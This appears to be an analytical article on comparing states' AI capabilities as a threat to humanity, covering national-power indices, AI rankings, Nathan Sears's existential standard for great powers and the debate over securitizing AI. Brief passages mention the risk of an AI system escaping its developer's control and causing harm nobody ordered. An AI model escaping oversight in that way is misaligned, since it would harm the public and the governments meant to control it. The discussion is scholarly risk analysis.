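# Comparing states' AI capabilities as a threat to humanity

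## How is a state's power in AI usually measured, and why is a threat to humanity a different question?

Governments, research institutes and media companies regularly rank the world's states by their strength in artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these rankings serve economic policy, where a ministry wants to know whether its country attracts investment, trains engineers and puts the technology to use. A different question, which belongs to international relations and AI governance, is which states have the material means in AI to contribute to a global catastrophe, and how anyone could tell. The political scientist Nathan Sears made this question more pointed in 2021, when he proposed counting a state as a great power if its capabilities threaten humanity's existence. The economic rankings cover dozens of states, but they are mostly unsuitable for answering this question because of how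 their makers put them together.

### Terms

An existential threat is a danger that could cause human extinction or the lasting collapse of civilisation. Catastrophic risk is broader, because it is the chance of any harm on a global scale, including harm that falls short of extinction. A pandemic that killed two hundred million people and then ended would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. A state may well be able to cause a global catastrophe without being able to cause an existential one.

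Material capabilities are the countable resources a state can use, such as weapons, industry, chips and electricity. *The Balance of Power and War*, a course text on international conflict, cites the realist Hans Morgenthau's broader list of nine components of national power, which includes industrial capacity and population but also national character, morale and the quality of diplomacy. Conflict researchers have mostly kept the countable components because they fit into a dataset.

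Computing power is the countable resource most specific to AI. To train a model, a developer runs it over large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each at 40 percent of its maximum speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the training compute is about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A thousand such chips would reach the same total in a thousand days, so training compute is related to the number of chips a state owns but is not the same measure.

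A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may not be one today. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whichever state its developer works in.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

Political scientists had a standard score for national power long before anyone ranked states by AI. J. David Singer created the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars and on the states that fight them. It has six components, and for each of them one takes the state's share of the world total. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

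$$\text{CINC} = \frac{TPR + UPR + ISPR + ECR + MER + MPR}{6}$$

Here each term is the state's share of a world total: TPR for population, UPR for urban population, ISPR for iron and steel production, ECR for primary energy consumption, MER for military expenditure and MPR for military personnel. The score runs from 0 to 1. According to *cow_nmc*, part of the documentation for the peace research software package peacesciencer, a state would score 1 only if it accounted for the entire world total on all six measures. The highest scores in the data belong to the United States in 1945.

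In 2007 China scored 0.199 on the Correlates of War index of material capabilities, the United States 0.142, and India, in third place, 0.073. *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* extends the series to 2022, so the 2007 scores are used here to show how the index behaves, not to describe the present. Two of its six components count inhabitants and a third counts soldiers, which strongly favours populous states. The components are also weighted equally, so a state that accounted for all the world's military spending and had nothing else would score only one sixth, or 0.167, which is less than China scored in 2007.

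CINC is still very widely used. The Korbel School, the University of Denver's school of international studies, names it and economic size as the two most popular measures of state power in quantitative research. Its choice of components is easy to defend for studying wars between industrial armies.

CINC is much harder to defend as a measure of a state's ability to end civilisation. The index covers military budgets and personnel but not weapons. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, scored 0.043 in 2007, while Russia, which holds one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, scored 0.039. Brazil, also without nuclear weapons, scored 0.025, above both the United Kingdom (0.021) and France (0.019), which have them. Using CINC to find the states able to destroy civilisation would therefore have misidentified those able to do so with nuclear weapons, the field where the answer is best known. The index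 also has no component for chips, software or scientific skill.

A less obvious gap comes from measuring power in shares, which always add up to 1 across all states. If every state multiplied its forces by ten overnight, each would keep the same score, though they could do far more damage. An index of shares can therefore show which states have gained on others, but not that all of them have become more dangerous.

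### How the AI rankings work

An AI ranking is nearly always a composite index: a single score that its makers obtain by rescaling several indicators, weighting them and combining them. Rescaling is necessary because one cannot add patents to dollars. A common method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest state 0, the highest 100, and everyone else a place in proportion between them:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

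Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading state has a million AI chips, another has 50,000 and the last has none. They score 100, 5 and 0. If the leader doubles its stock the following year, the middle state's score falls to 2.5 even though it still has 50,000 chips. The score measures how far a state is behind the leader, so it doesn't show how much the state's chips can do.

The best-known AI ranking comes from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars" and weighted by a panel of experts. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, extended the data through 2024 and shortened the list of indicators. The news site AI Spectrum India reports that the list went from 42 indicators to 23, in seven pillars. Business Standard's *India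 placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China* (2026) lists these as research and development, responsible AI, economy, talent, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. The United States leads with 78.60 points out of 100, followed by China with 36.95, India with 21.59, South Korea with 17.24 and the United Kingdom with 16.64, according to Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026).

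The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, compares 46 countries on 41 indicators. Its index has the same two leaders as Stanford's, but with a much smaller gap between them. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, a news report on the index's launch, gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. The American score is almost the same as Stanford's, but the Chinese score is more than 23 points higher. A later year of data might explain a little of that difference. But for 2024, which Stanford's data also cover, the Chinese institute had the two countries 19.96 points apart, and Stanford had them 41.65 apart. A score twice as high does not mean twice the AI strength, so the scores do not show that China has 47 percent of America's strength (using Stanford's index) or 77 percent (using the Chinese one). They rank states within one index, and the gaps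 between them depend on what its makers chose to count.

### What the makers choose to count

Those choices can also change the order. *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) places the United Kingdom third for 2023, behind the United States and China. In the ranking for 2024, India is third. Between the two editions, Stanford merged its education, workforce and diversity indicators into a single talent pillar, a change that AI Spectrum India says closely fits India's strengths. India may have overtaken the United Kingdom, or the new method may explain the change in rank, and the two published rankings are not enough to tell which. On talent, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, finds that whether the United States or China leads can depend on the metric.

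Some of what the Stanford ranking counts has no bearing on danger. Infobae names public opinion, along with infrastructure, as one of the two main reasons South Korea ranks fourth. Public enthusiasm for AI probably helps companies sell it, but it does not make a model better at finding vulnerabilities in a power grid's software. The "responsible AI" pillar is even less suited to measuring danger, since it raises a country's score for work that should, if anything, make its systems safer.

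Other indicators are relevant but measure the wrong part of a state's AI capability. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion. According to Infobae, this comparison understates China's total spending because state guidance funds, which pay for much of its AI industry, don't count as private investment. Stanford's ranking of 36 countries also omits Taiwan, even though a single foundry there makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

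Rankings also go out of date quickly. The same report estimates that this computing power has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, a ranking whose data stop at the end of 2024 would understate computing power by a factor of about eleven two years later. The order of the countries might still be largely accurate, but an estimate of what any of them could build would not be.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the public page for Stanford HAI's ranking, openly describes its default weights as the team's own judgement of what matters, and users can replace them with their own. But even if a user gives all the weight to infrastructure, each country's score is still relative to the leading country's.

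### Total size or size per head

Anyone ranking countries also has to decide whether to count what each country has in total or per inhabitant. Tortoise Media, a British news company, did both in its Global AI Index. According to SecurityInformed, the 2024 edition combines absolute indicators, which measure the scale of a country's AI capacity, with relative ones, which measure its intensity given the country's population and economy. The index now appears under the Observer newspaper's name. Taiwan News reports that it covers 93 countries with 108 indicators, sorted under implementation, innovation and investment, and that the United States and China lead, followed by Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Singapore has about six million people, so its third place makes sense only if intensity counts for a lot.

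The same effect appears in the 2023 edition of Stanford's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, where smaller nations such as Singapore rank higher when countries are compared per head.

The World Innovation, Technology and Services Alliance (WITSA), a federation of technology industry associations, built its whole index on this principle. WITSA's *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026) scores 105 economies on up to 83 indicators, adjusted for the size of the economy where relevant. The seven pillars are infrastructure, talent, entrepreneurship, use cases, data, policy and investments. WITSA deliberately publishes no overall ranking, so no state leads the index. North America has the highest regional average, 80.7, ahead of Europe at 58.5 and Asia-Pacific at 43.6, though the North American figure rests on two economies. WITSA's benchmark for each pillar is the average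 of the 26 best economies on that pillar. None of the 105 economies reaches the benchmark on all seven pillars, and the United States misses it on talent and data.

According to WITSA's *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026), scoring per head allows a small economy that has built real depth to be compared fairly with a much larger one. That comparison is useful to a small country's finance minister. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whatever the population of the country that trained it. Suppose one state has 10 million inhabitants and 10,000 chips, and another has a billion inhabitants and 500,000 chips. The small state has twice as many chips per head, but the large one can run a training project fifty times the size. WITSA also publishes a second set of scores that takes absolute scale into account. Those would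 be the better starting point for comparing threats, though they still include the per-head figures.

WITSA's main finding reflects its index's focus on economic growth. Entrepreneurship and investments track an economy's overall score most closely, and WITSA (2026) describes entrepreneurship as the scarce and decisive capability, with an average score of 30.6 against 62.8 for data. That may be right about growth, but a government laboratory with a large cluster of chips and no start-ups around it would score badly on such a measure and could still train a dangerous model.

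### France, the United States and Norway

*The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (Fierce Network, 2026), an opinion article by the communications analyst Stephen Saunders, scores 24 economies on six equally weighted dimensions: governance and execution, utilities, connectivity, AI and compute, productive deployment of AI, and operational sovereignty (the ability to keep one's systems running under disruption). The resulting ranking looks strange. China comes first with 96.0 points, followed by South Korea with 94.2 and Sweden with 92.5, while France has 88.8, the United States 88.7 and Norway 88.5.

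Saunders warns against reading anything into differences this small and treats the three countries as a cluster. Some of his inputs are structured judgements rather than measurements, so another reasonable assessor could easily have changed the scores by more than 0.3 points. The result can mean that the three countries, averaged over six very different dimensions, are about equally good places to put AI to economic use. It cannot mean that Norway and the United States could build the same AI systems, and Saunders calls the United States dominant in frontier AI and compute. Because the six dimensions have equal weight, a country that trails by 30 points on AI and compute loses only 5 points in the total. It can make up those points by being 6 points ahead on each of the other five dimensions, through strengths such as good fibre networks and a reliable electricity grid.

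Fierce Network shows how much its ranking depends on the method. The United States ranks tenth, but it rises to third with extra weight on AI and compute and drops to eleventh with extra weight on physical infrastructure. It stays tenth with a geometric mean, which penalises serious weaknesses. The article also gives half credit for infrastructure under construction and a quarter for projects with firm financing. That is sensible for an economic outlook, but a data centre can't train models while it is still being built.

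Set side by side, the rankings agree on rather little below the top two places, and Saunders's does not agree even on those.

| Country | Stanford, as listed by Infobae | Observer, as listed by Taiwan News | Fierce Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| India | 3 | below 16 | 18 |
| South Korea | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Singapore | 6 | 3 | 4 |
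| Canada | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| France | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| Germany | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The three cover different sets of countries, which explains a little of the spread. Most of it arises because they measure different things under similar titles.

### Why an average cannot find a threshold

A hypothetical example with perfect data shows that better data would not fix this. The example scores two states on three indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

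| | Compute | Talent | Adoption | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 54.3 |
| State B | 5 | 90 | 90 | 61.7 | 34.3 |

For the arithmetic mean one adds the three scores and divides by three, and B comes out slightly ahead. For the geometric mean one multiplies them and takes the cube root:

$$\sqrt[3]{100 \times 40 \times 40} \approx 54.3 \qquad \sqrt[3]{5 \times 90 \times 90} \approx 34.3$$

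Now A leads by twenty points. Both methods are defensible. The arithmetic mean lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, point for point, while under the geometric mean one low score pulls down the total and a single zero makes it zero. The weights matter just as much. Raising compute's weight in the arithmetic mean from a third to 35 percent, and splitting the rest equally between the other two, puts A ahead of B by 61 to 60.25. That change is less than two percentage points, and no panel of experts can claim to know the right weight that precisely.

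Suppose next that training a certain dangerous system requires a compute score of at least 50. A can train it and B cannot, whichever mean is used to compare them. Raising B's talent and adoption scores to 100 would not change this. Neither mean tests for a minimum, although the geometric mean penalizes low scores more heavily. A State C with scores of 40 for compute and 100 for both talent and adoption would beat A on both the arithmetic mean (80) and the geometric mean (73.7), yet still lack the compute. Finding out who can train the system requires looking at the compute scores separately.

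Even the compute column can mislead, because it scores states relative to the leader, while training a dangerous system takes an absolute amount of chips, electricity and time. In the earlier example, a state with 50,000 chips scored 5 and the leader, with a million, scored 100. If the dangerous system takes 40,000 chips to train, both states can build it, despite the first state's low score. If it takes 500,000, only the leader can, and if it takes two million, neither can. If a developer has already trained such a system and released it as an open-weight model, a state needs only enough compute to run it, which may be far less than training requires.

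### Three separate questions

The rankings compare how good states are at AI, and that is a sound question. The answer has many components, and strength in one may reasonably offset weakness in another, so an ordered list is a natural way to present it. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts the existing indexes into one category for AI development and adoption and another for governance, ethics and democratic values, with a few in both, but neither category covers what a state could destroy.

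Whether a state can threaten a rival depends on what it can do to that rival and how well the rival can defend itself, so the same cyber tool may be a serious threat to one neighbour and a nuisance to another. A state can threaten a rival with ordinary AI, such as target-recognition software on cheap drones, without coming close to endangering the world. This question is also the closest to the older study of power. The Korbel School, in its alternatives to CINC, defines power as a state's potential to bring about the outcomes it desires in the international system.

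The ability to endanger everyone does not fit that definition, because a state can cause a catastrophe it does not want. Its laboratory might lose control of a system, or its weapon might spread further than the designers intended, and the state would gain nothing. Any number of states could have this ability, and a ranking does not show how many do. Two rivals with equally capable models would tie, though each might be able to cause harm that reached both of them and everyone else. It is also possible that no state has the means yet, and a ranking would still put one first. Comparing states as threats requires defining how much capability is enough for a catastrophe, then finding evidence, state by state, of who has that much.

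## When does a state count as able to threaten humanity?

In *Great Powers, Polarity, and Existential Threats to Humanity* (2021), Sears asked which states have the material capacity to destroy humanity. His only condition for counting a state as a great power was that its national capabilities constitute an existential threat to humanity. Under this existential standard, a rich state with a large army but no means of ending civilisation is not a great power.

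Scholars of international relations count great powers partly to describe the system as a whole. The Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on security policy, defines polarity in its most basic sense as the number of great powers. A system with one great power is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with more is multipolar. Sears tested eight leading states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) against the threats of nuclear war, climate change and AI. Only China, Russia and the United States met the standard, so he called the system multipolar.

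*Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute written after Sears's death by a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sums up Sears's approach as asking who can destroy the world. It contrasts this with the habit of counting army divisions.

The abstract of the 2021 paper gives each state one verdict covering nuclear war, climate change and AI together, with no separate scores and no indicators for AI. Russia may have qualified because of its AI, or its nuclear weapons may have been enough. The abstract is therefore weak evidence about any state's AI, and readers have to infer the likely reasons for each verdict from other data.

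The standard grew out of a framework in Sears's *Existential security* (2020). Sears argued that security policy should protect humankind as a whole, not only states or individual citizens, from human-made dangers that could at least bring down civilisation. In other work, he argued that weapons and technologies, which he called the "forces of destruction", had become too powerful for war and the balance of power to keep people safe. This helps explain why the 2021 paper measures states' capabilities but not their intentions.

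### Nuclear arsenals and the choice of a threshold

The existential standard fits nuclear weapons best, because researchers have estimated how much harm a given number of them would cause. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) modelled this for wars of different sizes, assuming that countries stop trading food. In their model, a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, leaves about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. The number rises to about 2.1 billion with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, and to about 5.3 billion with 4,400 such weapons, which represents a war between the United States and Russia.

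These numbers depend heavily on how much soot rises and how high. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated an exchange of 100 weapons between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Even the worst case would not kill everyone, so whether it counts as existential depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, a Cardiff University working paper, draws on research by Seth Baum and colleagues, who think recovery is not guaranteed and that rebuilding industry would be especially hard.

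Still, one can compare these estimates with actual arsenals. The table uses figures for 2021, the year of Sears's paper. The warhead counts are for January and come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the rounded shares of fossil carbon dioxide emissions come from the Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists.

| State | Nuclear warheads | Share of world emissions | Great power for Sears |
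|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,255 | 5% | yes |
| United States | 5,550 | 14% | yes |
| China | 350 | 31% | yes |
| France | 290 | 1% | no |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 1% | no |
| India | 156 | 7% | no |
| Germany | 0 | 2% | no |
| Japan | 0 | 3% | no |

If 100 weapons are enough, all six nuclear-armed states in the table qualify. If it takes 250, only Russia, the United States, China and France qualify. At 4,400, only Russia and the United States do, and the United States only if one counts retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. None of these thresholds produces Sears's list of three states. A threshold based on warhead numbers alone would have to fall between France's 290 and China's 350 to produce it, and that is a narrow gap for such a large difference in status.

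Other criteria could also produce Sears's list. Some Chinese missiles carry very large warheads, so total explosive power would separate China from France more clearly than the number of warheads does. China may also have qualified through its emissions or its AI. SIPRI's estimate for China had risen to about 600 warheads by January 2025, so the gap between China and France is much wider today than when Sears wrote.

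Sears's choice of candidates is another problem. He tested Germany and Japan, which had no nuclear warheads, but not Pakistan, which had about 165 in January 2021, slightly more than India. Starting from the leading states makes sense for deciding which of them deserve to be called great powers. But a test of who could destroy civilisation should select candidates by that capability, and these may include states that nobody would call leading.

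### Emissions have no such threshold

Climate change is harder to fit into the standard because warming depends on the total emissions of all countries. China produced 31 percent of the world's fossil emissions in 2021, but if it had stopped that year, the other 69 percent would still have warmed the planet. China's share measures its contribution to the problem, but doesn't establish whether it could cause a collapse by itself.

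A comparison by shares also needs a cut-off, which the data do not determine. India's emissions in 2021 were higher than Russia's, so any cut-off based on current emissions that included Russia would also have included India. But Russia's cumulative emissions since the industrial revolution are about twice India's. Both measures are reasonable. Russia is therefore probably on Sears's list because of its nuclear weapons, which would have been enough without the other two threats.

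It is also far from settled whether climate change is existential in Sears's sense. Severe warming could kill very large numbers of people and still leave a functioning civilisation. A big emitter would then be adding to a catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

### Must one state be enough?

The phrase "constitute an existential threat" suggests that a state's capabilities must be enough without anyone else's. That is only one of three conditions that a comparison could use. Let $c_i$ be the capability of state $i$, and let $T$ be the amount needed for a catastrophe. A state is sufficient if

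$$c_i \geq T$$

It is necessary if the total reaches the threshold with its capability included and falls short without it:

$$\sum_j c_j \geq T \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j c_j - c_i < T$$

And it contributes if $c_i$ is greater than zero.

Four states might have capabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10, when causing a catastrophe takes a total of at least 80. Together they have 100, but none of them is sufficient alone. If the state with 40 gives up its capability, the total falls to 60 and the danger is gone. The same happens if the state with 30 does so, because the total falls to 70. The total is still 80 without the state with 20, and 90 without the state with 10, so neither of those is necessary, though all four contribute. Asking which states are able to cause the catastrophe therefore gives a different answer (none) from asking which states have to change (the two with the most capability).

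Climate change resembles this example, except that the damage grows with every tonne emitted rather than beginning at a single point. Nuclear war is closer to the opposite case. If the American and Russian arsenals are each large enough to end civilisation, each state is sufficient but neither is necessary, because disarming one would leave the other able to do it. Both states therefore easily meet the existential standard, but if the standard is read strictly, perhaps no state meets it through its emissions.

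One could keep the standard by reading "constitute" as "contribute to". All eight states, including Germany, would then meet it on climate change, and it would no longer distinguish great powers from the rest unless someone added a minimum share of emissions. It would be workable to require that a state's nuclear weapons be sufficient on their own to threaten humanity, but that its emissions only be a large share of the total. However, that would mean using two different standards.

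### What AI adds to the difficulty

The threshold for AI is unknown. Researchers disagree about whether AI could ever cause human extinction or lasting collapse, and those who think it could don't agree on how capable a system would have to be. Anyone who rejects the danger altogether would conclude that no state meets the standard, however many chips it owns, while anyone who accepts it still has to specify which capability matters and how much of it is too much. Climate models can estimate the effects of soot from a nuclear war, but there is no comparable model for estimating deaths from a state's chips or its AI systems' test scores.

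Sears's teaching offers some clues to how he saw the danger, but not to how he measured it. In the summer of 2021 he taught *Topics in International Politics II, Great Power Politics* (Sears, 2021). The last session used AI and climate change as its two cases, and its key concepts included "technological loss-of-control" and climate tipping points. The recommended reading included Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report on managing the loss of control while many militaries compete for technological superiority.

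Loss of control of AI does not fit the model of an arsenal well. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous mainly because a government might use it, although accidents are possible. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could do harm that the government had neither ordered nor known about. Sears's standard is about capabilities, so it could include a state where this might happen, but only if "capability" covers harm that a state could cause by mistake.

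There is also the chance to consider, as well as the size, of the harm. Suppose that several states run AI projects, that any one of these could cause a catastrophe alone, and that the chances are independent of each other. If $p_i$ is the chance for state $i$, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

With invented chances of 3, 3 and 1 percent for three states, $P$ is about 6.9 percent, or 5.9 percent without the third state. The third state could cause the whole catastrophe by itself, so it would meet a test of sufficiency, even though it adds only about one percentage point to the risk.

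The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the third state's project frightens the other two into taking more risks, it contributes more than one point, because part of its contribution is counted in its rivals' figures. For AI, it is therefore better to ask both whether each state could cause a catastrophe alone and how much it adds to the chance of one. A state may rank high on one measure and low on the other.

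### Threats to states, and great powers without the threat to humanity

The political scientists Bryan Early and Victor Asal built the Nuclear Annihilation Threat Index to rate a narrower kind of existential threat, the one that nuclear arsenals pose to the survival of other states. A handful of warheads could destroy a city-state with little effect on harvests elsewhere, but would leave most of a continent-sized country standing. A small arsenal can therefore threaten a neighbour's survival without coming close to threatening humanity's.

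Nuclear winter could starve people in countries that neither fought in the war nor were targeted, so a measure built from pairs of states would miss much of the harm. For AI too, it would be useful to measure both the threat between pairs of states and the threat to humanity as a whole.

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, returns to the traditional definition of a great power. In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), she compares states' economic and military resources with those of past great powers and finds that only the United States and China qualify today. *The Multipolar Mirage* reaches the same conclusion and uses it to predict a contest over influence in East Asia, with China gradually using economic pressure to get its neighbours to distance themselves from Washington.

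Lind's list has two great powers and Sears's has three, because only Sears's includes Russia. Russia's economy is far smaller than the American or the Chinese one, but its nuclear arsenal is not. The two measures don't really contradict each other, because a list of states that can compete for influence across the world can reasonably leave Russia out, while it would be absurd to omit it from a list of states that could end civilisation.

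Others identify the same three states as Sears without using his standard. Lynch (2024), in a chapter from the US National Defense University, requires a great power to have unusual capabilities, to use them for broad interests beyond its own region, and to be seen and treated as powerful by other states. He finds that the United States, China and Russia qualify, but warns that this may not last because one of them could decline steeply. The realist John Mearsheimer counts the same three and dates the change from a unipolar to a multipolar world to about 2017. In a reply to his essay, Goddard, MacDonald and Nexon worry that multipolarity, together with his narrow focus on military power, could make a war between great powers look inevitable. Another reply to the essay calls his description of the present system as multipolar a glaring problem.

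The overlap between Sears and Lynch does little to confirm either test. Large states tend to have large arsenals, large emissions and large technology industries, so quite different tests may pick out the same few states. If a small state acquired a very dangerous AI system, Sears would have to call that state a great power, but Lynch would do so only if it also had wide interests and other states treated it as a great power.

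### What the comparison was for

In the abstract of his 2021 paper, Sears draws three implications from his list: the great powers have unequal power, they carry a differential responsibility, and they could manage existential threats together. He did not want the list used as a ranking. "Great power management" is a term from the English School of international relations, whose members think great powers have special duties to keep order as well as special privileges. Sears made it a key concept of his course and assigned Steven Bernstein's article on why great powers have taken so little of this responsibility for the environment.

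Nearly two hundred governments can rarely agree on strict limits, but if three of them have most of the dangerous capabilities, an agreement among the three could remove most of the danger. A state that can end civilisation also owes other people more caution than a state that can't, regardless of either state's wealth or voting rights in the United Nations.

A single list of states has a drawback here, because different states matter for different threats. A treaty on nuclear stockpiles would be of little use without Russia, and an agreement on emissions would need India, which is not one of Sears's three great powers. Which states an agreement on AI would need depends on evidence about AI, not on which states have nuclear weapons. If diplomats invited only those three states to talks on all three subjects, they would probably include a state with little to contribute to one of the talks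 and leave out another whose consent they needed.

It may also be unwise to call states great powers because they can destroy humanity. Governments want status, and many have spent heavily to get it. A state that wants to be recognized as a great power could conclude that it needs a dangerous capability. Sears meant the title to carry duties, but nobody can make a government accept them.

### When fear of a rival takes over

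Sears's dissertation is about what he saw as a greater obstacle to joint management. It builds on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed to explain how an issue becomes a matter of security. A leader declares that something threatens a group's survival, and if the relevant audience accepts this, measures that would normally be out of the question become possible. The number of deaths does not decide whether an issue becomes a matter of security. A government that loses thousands of people a year on its roads passes safety rules, but it would go to war if a neighbour's army killed as many.

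Securitization is called macrosecuritization when the group to be protected is larger than a state. Sears, who takes that group to be humankind, asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. He found that the main cause is whether the great powers agree or compete with each other. They have room to cooperate if the prevailing story is that humanity is in danger, but if the story is that another nation endangers their own, they put their own power first, and fear of the rival displaces fear of the shared danger.

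The dissertation names three conditions that influence which story prevails: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the power and goals of the domestic groups that argue for each story, and political leaders' beliefs about the threats. Sears studied in depth the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the making of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), and AI from 2014 onwards.

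In Belfield's longer list of the outcomes Sears wanted to explain, the great powers came to treat nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as existential threats that called for extraordinary action, but not international control of atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, AI or the loss of biodiversity. Belfield doubts some of this sorting. He asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention can be a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that the control of anti-ballistic missiles was an excellent example of cooperation between great powers.

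His doubt about the Convention matters a good deal for the theory. The signing of the treaty supports Sears, because the great powers agreed on a shared danger and acted. But one of them then secretly made the danger worse, and with so few cases, counting this one as a failure weakens the pattern. The reasoning may also be circular. If "failure" includes failing to deal with the danger, it is partly true by definition that failed macrosecuritization leaves people in danger. The claim that national rivalry causes the failure isn't circular, but it needs its own evidence.

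*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) explains the failures differently. It argues that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has succeeded. From the talks on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate between 1987 and 1992, it concludes that policy makers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats. A danger that seems permanent does not seem to require emergency measures now. This can happen even when states do not hate their rivals, so better relations between the great powers might not be enough to prevent it.

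Lewis-Jones blames deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Governments present the other side's weapons as the existential threat and their own as protection, which makes it harder to see the weapons on both sides as a danger to everyone. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the atomic bomb as a warning that states can adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then be unable to get rid of it, and describes long-term reliance on nuclear weapons as a recipe for catastrophe. If AI became part of deterrence in the same way, each state would have a reason to keep AI systems that it would rather nobody had.

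This worry also applies to comparisons like Sears's. An official in Washington who reads that China's capabilities constitute an existential threat to humanity may well remember only that China is a threat. Sears put the United States on the same list for the same reason, and quoting only the part about China misses the point of the finding. A government that wants to use such a comparison for cooperation has to apply the same threshold to itself and publish the result.

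### The argument over AI and national security

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 statements about AI from government agencies, technical and scientific organisations and the media. Some point to concrete adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others describe risks and recommend preventing them through ordinary regulation. The article also finds a tension between treating AI as a matter of national security and treating it as a danger to humanity as a whole.

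The best-known argument for the national-security view is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI. He expects AI systems far more capable than any human to arrive within years, and he thinks they would give their owner an overwhelming military advantage. He concludes that the United States must lead, and that its government will and should take charge of the most advanced work. He also acknowledges the danger of losing control of these systems, and thinks a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months, would leave a reasonable margin for making them safe.

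Critics who draw on Sears's dissertation regard Aschenbrenner's argument as national securitization of the kind that has failed before. They argue that he presents the race as a fact, but that telling Washington in an influential essay that a race is inevitable makes one more likely, and that Beijing can read the essay too. They also think he dismisses a pause and international cooperation too quickly. They take little comfort from the Manhattan Project, to which people often compare a government AI programme, because scientists who worried about the bomb had little influence on its use and even less afterwards.

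Another objection is that American primacy could make the world less safe, whereas Aschenbrenner assumes that a large lead would make it safer. A rival that expects to lose its ability to deter an attack has a strong reason to act before that happens. Between nuclear-armed states, this could cause a disaster well before any AI system did. And if the lead proved temporary, the leader would have provoked its rival without gaining lasting control over the technology.

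Supporters of the national-security view have several answers. One is that there is no world government to protect humanity, whereas defence ministries and intelligence agencies already exist and have large budgets and the attention of political leaders. Lewis-Jones, who wants humanity to come first, concedes much of this. He attributes the failure to protect humanity partly to the lack of any authority above the state, considers the prospects of global nuclear control marginal, and suggests that real success may require a world government. Someone who expects very dangerous AI within a few years can reasonably reply that a world government will come too late.

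A state could also become able to threaten humanity by stealing a model it could never have trained. If a company's security is weak, spies can copy the parameters of its best model. National-security agencies know more about stopping spies than most companies do, and better protection would reduce the number of states with dangerous capabilities. People can value this benefit even if they reject the rest of Aschenbrenner's programme.

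The argument about lead time has support within the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in early 2025 that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He thought this lead might even become lasting, since AI systems can help build better ones. A state could restrict chip exports and still hold talks with China, but it is harder to negotiate shared limits with a government while openly trying to keep it permanently behind.

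The history of arms control does not clearly favour either side. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they limited their missile defences in 1972, and each had national security reasons for doing so. If Belfield is right to call this a success, a government can fear its rival and still agree with it on a common danger. But the agreement left thousands of warheads in place, so it stabilised the rivalry without removing the threat to humanity.

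Appealing to humanity also carries risks. Belfield points out that securitization can justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies, and a government that claims to act for the survival of the species could excuse almost anything. Lewis-Jones (2025) accepts that if global measures go wrong, the harm is global too, but still treats existential security as an alternative to national security, with humanity as a single group worth protecting. Belfield sees less conflict between the two, because no nation survives if humanity does not.

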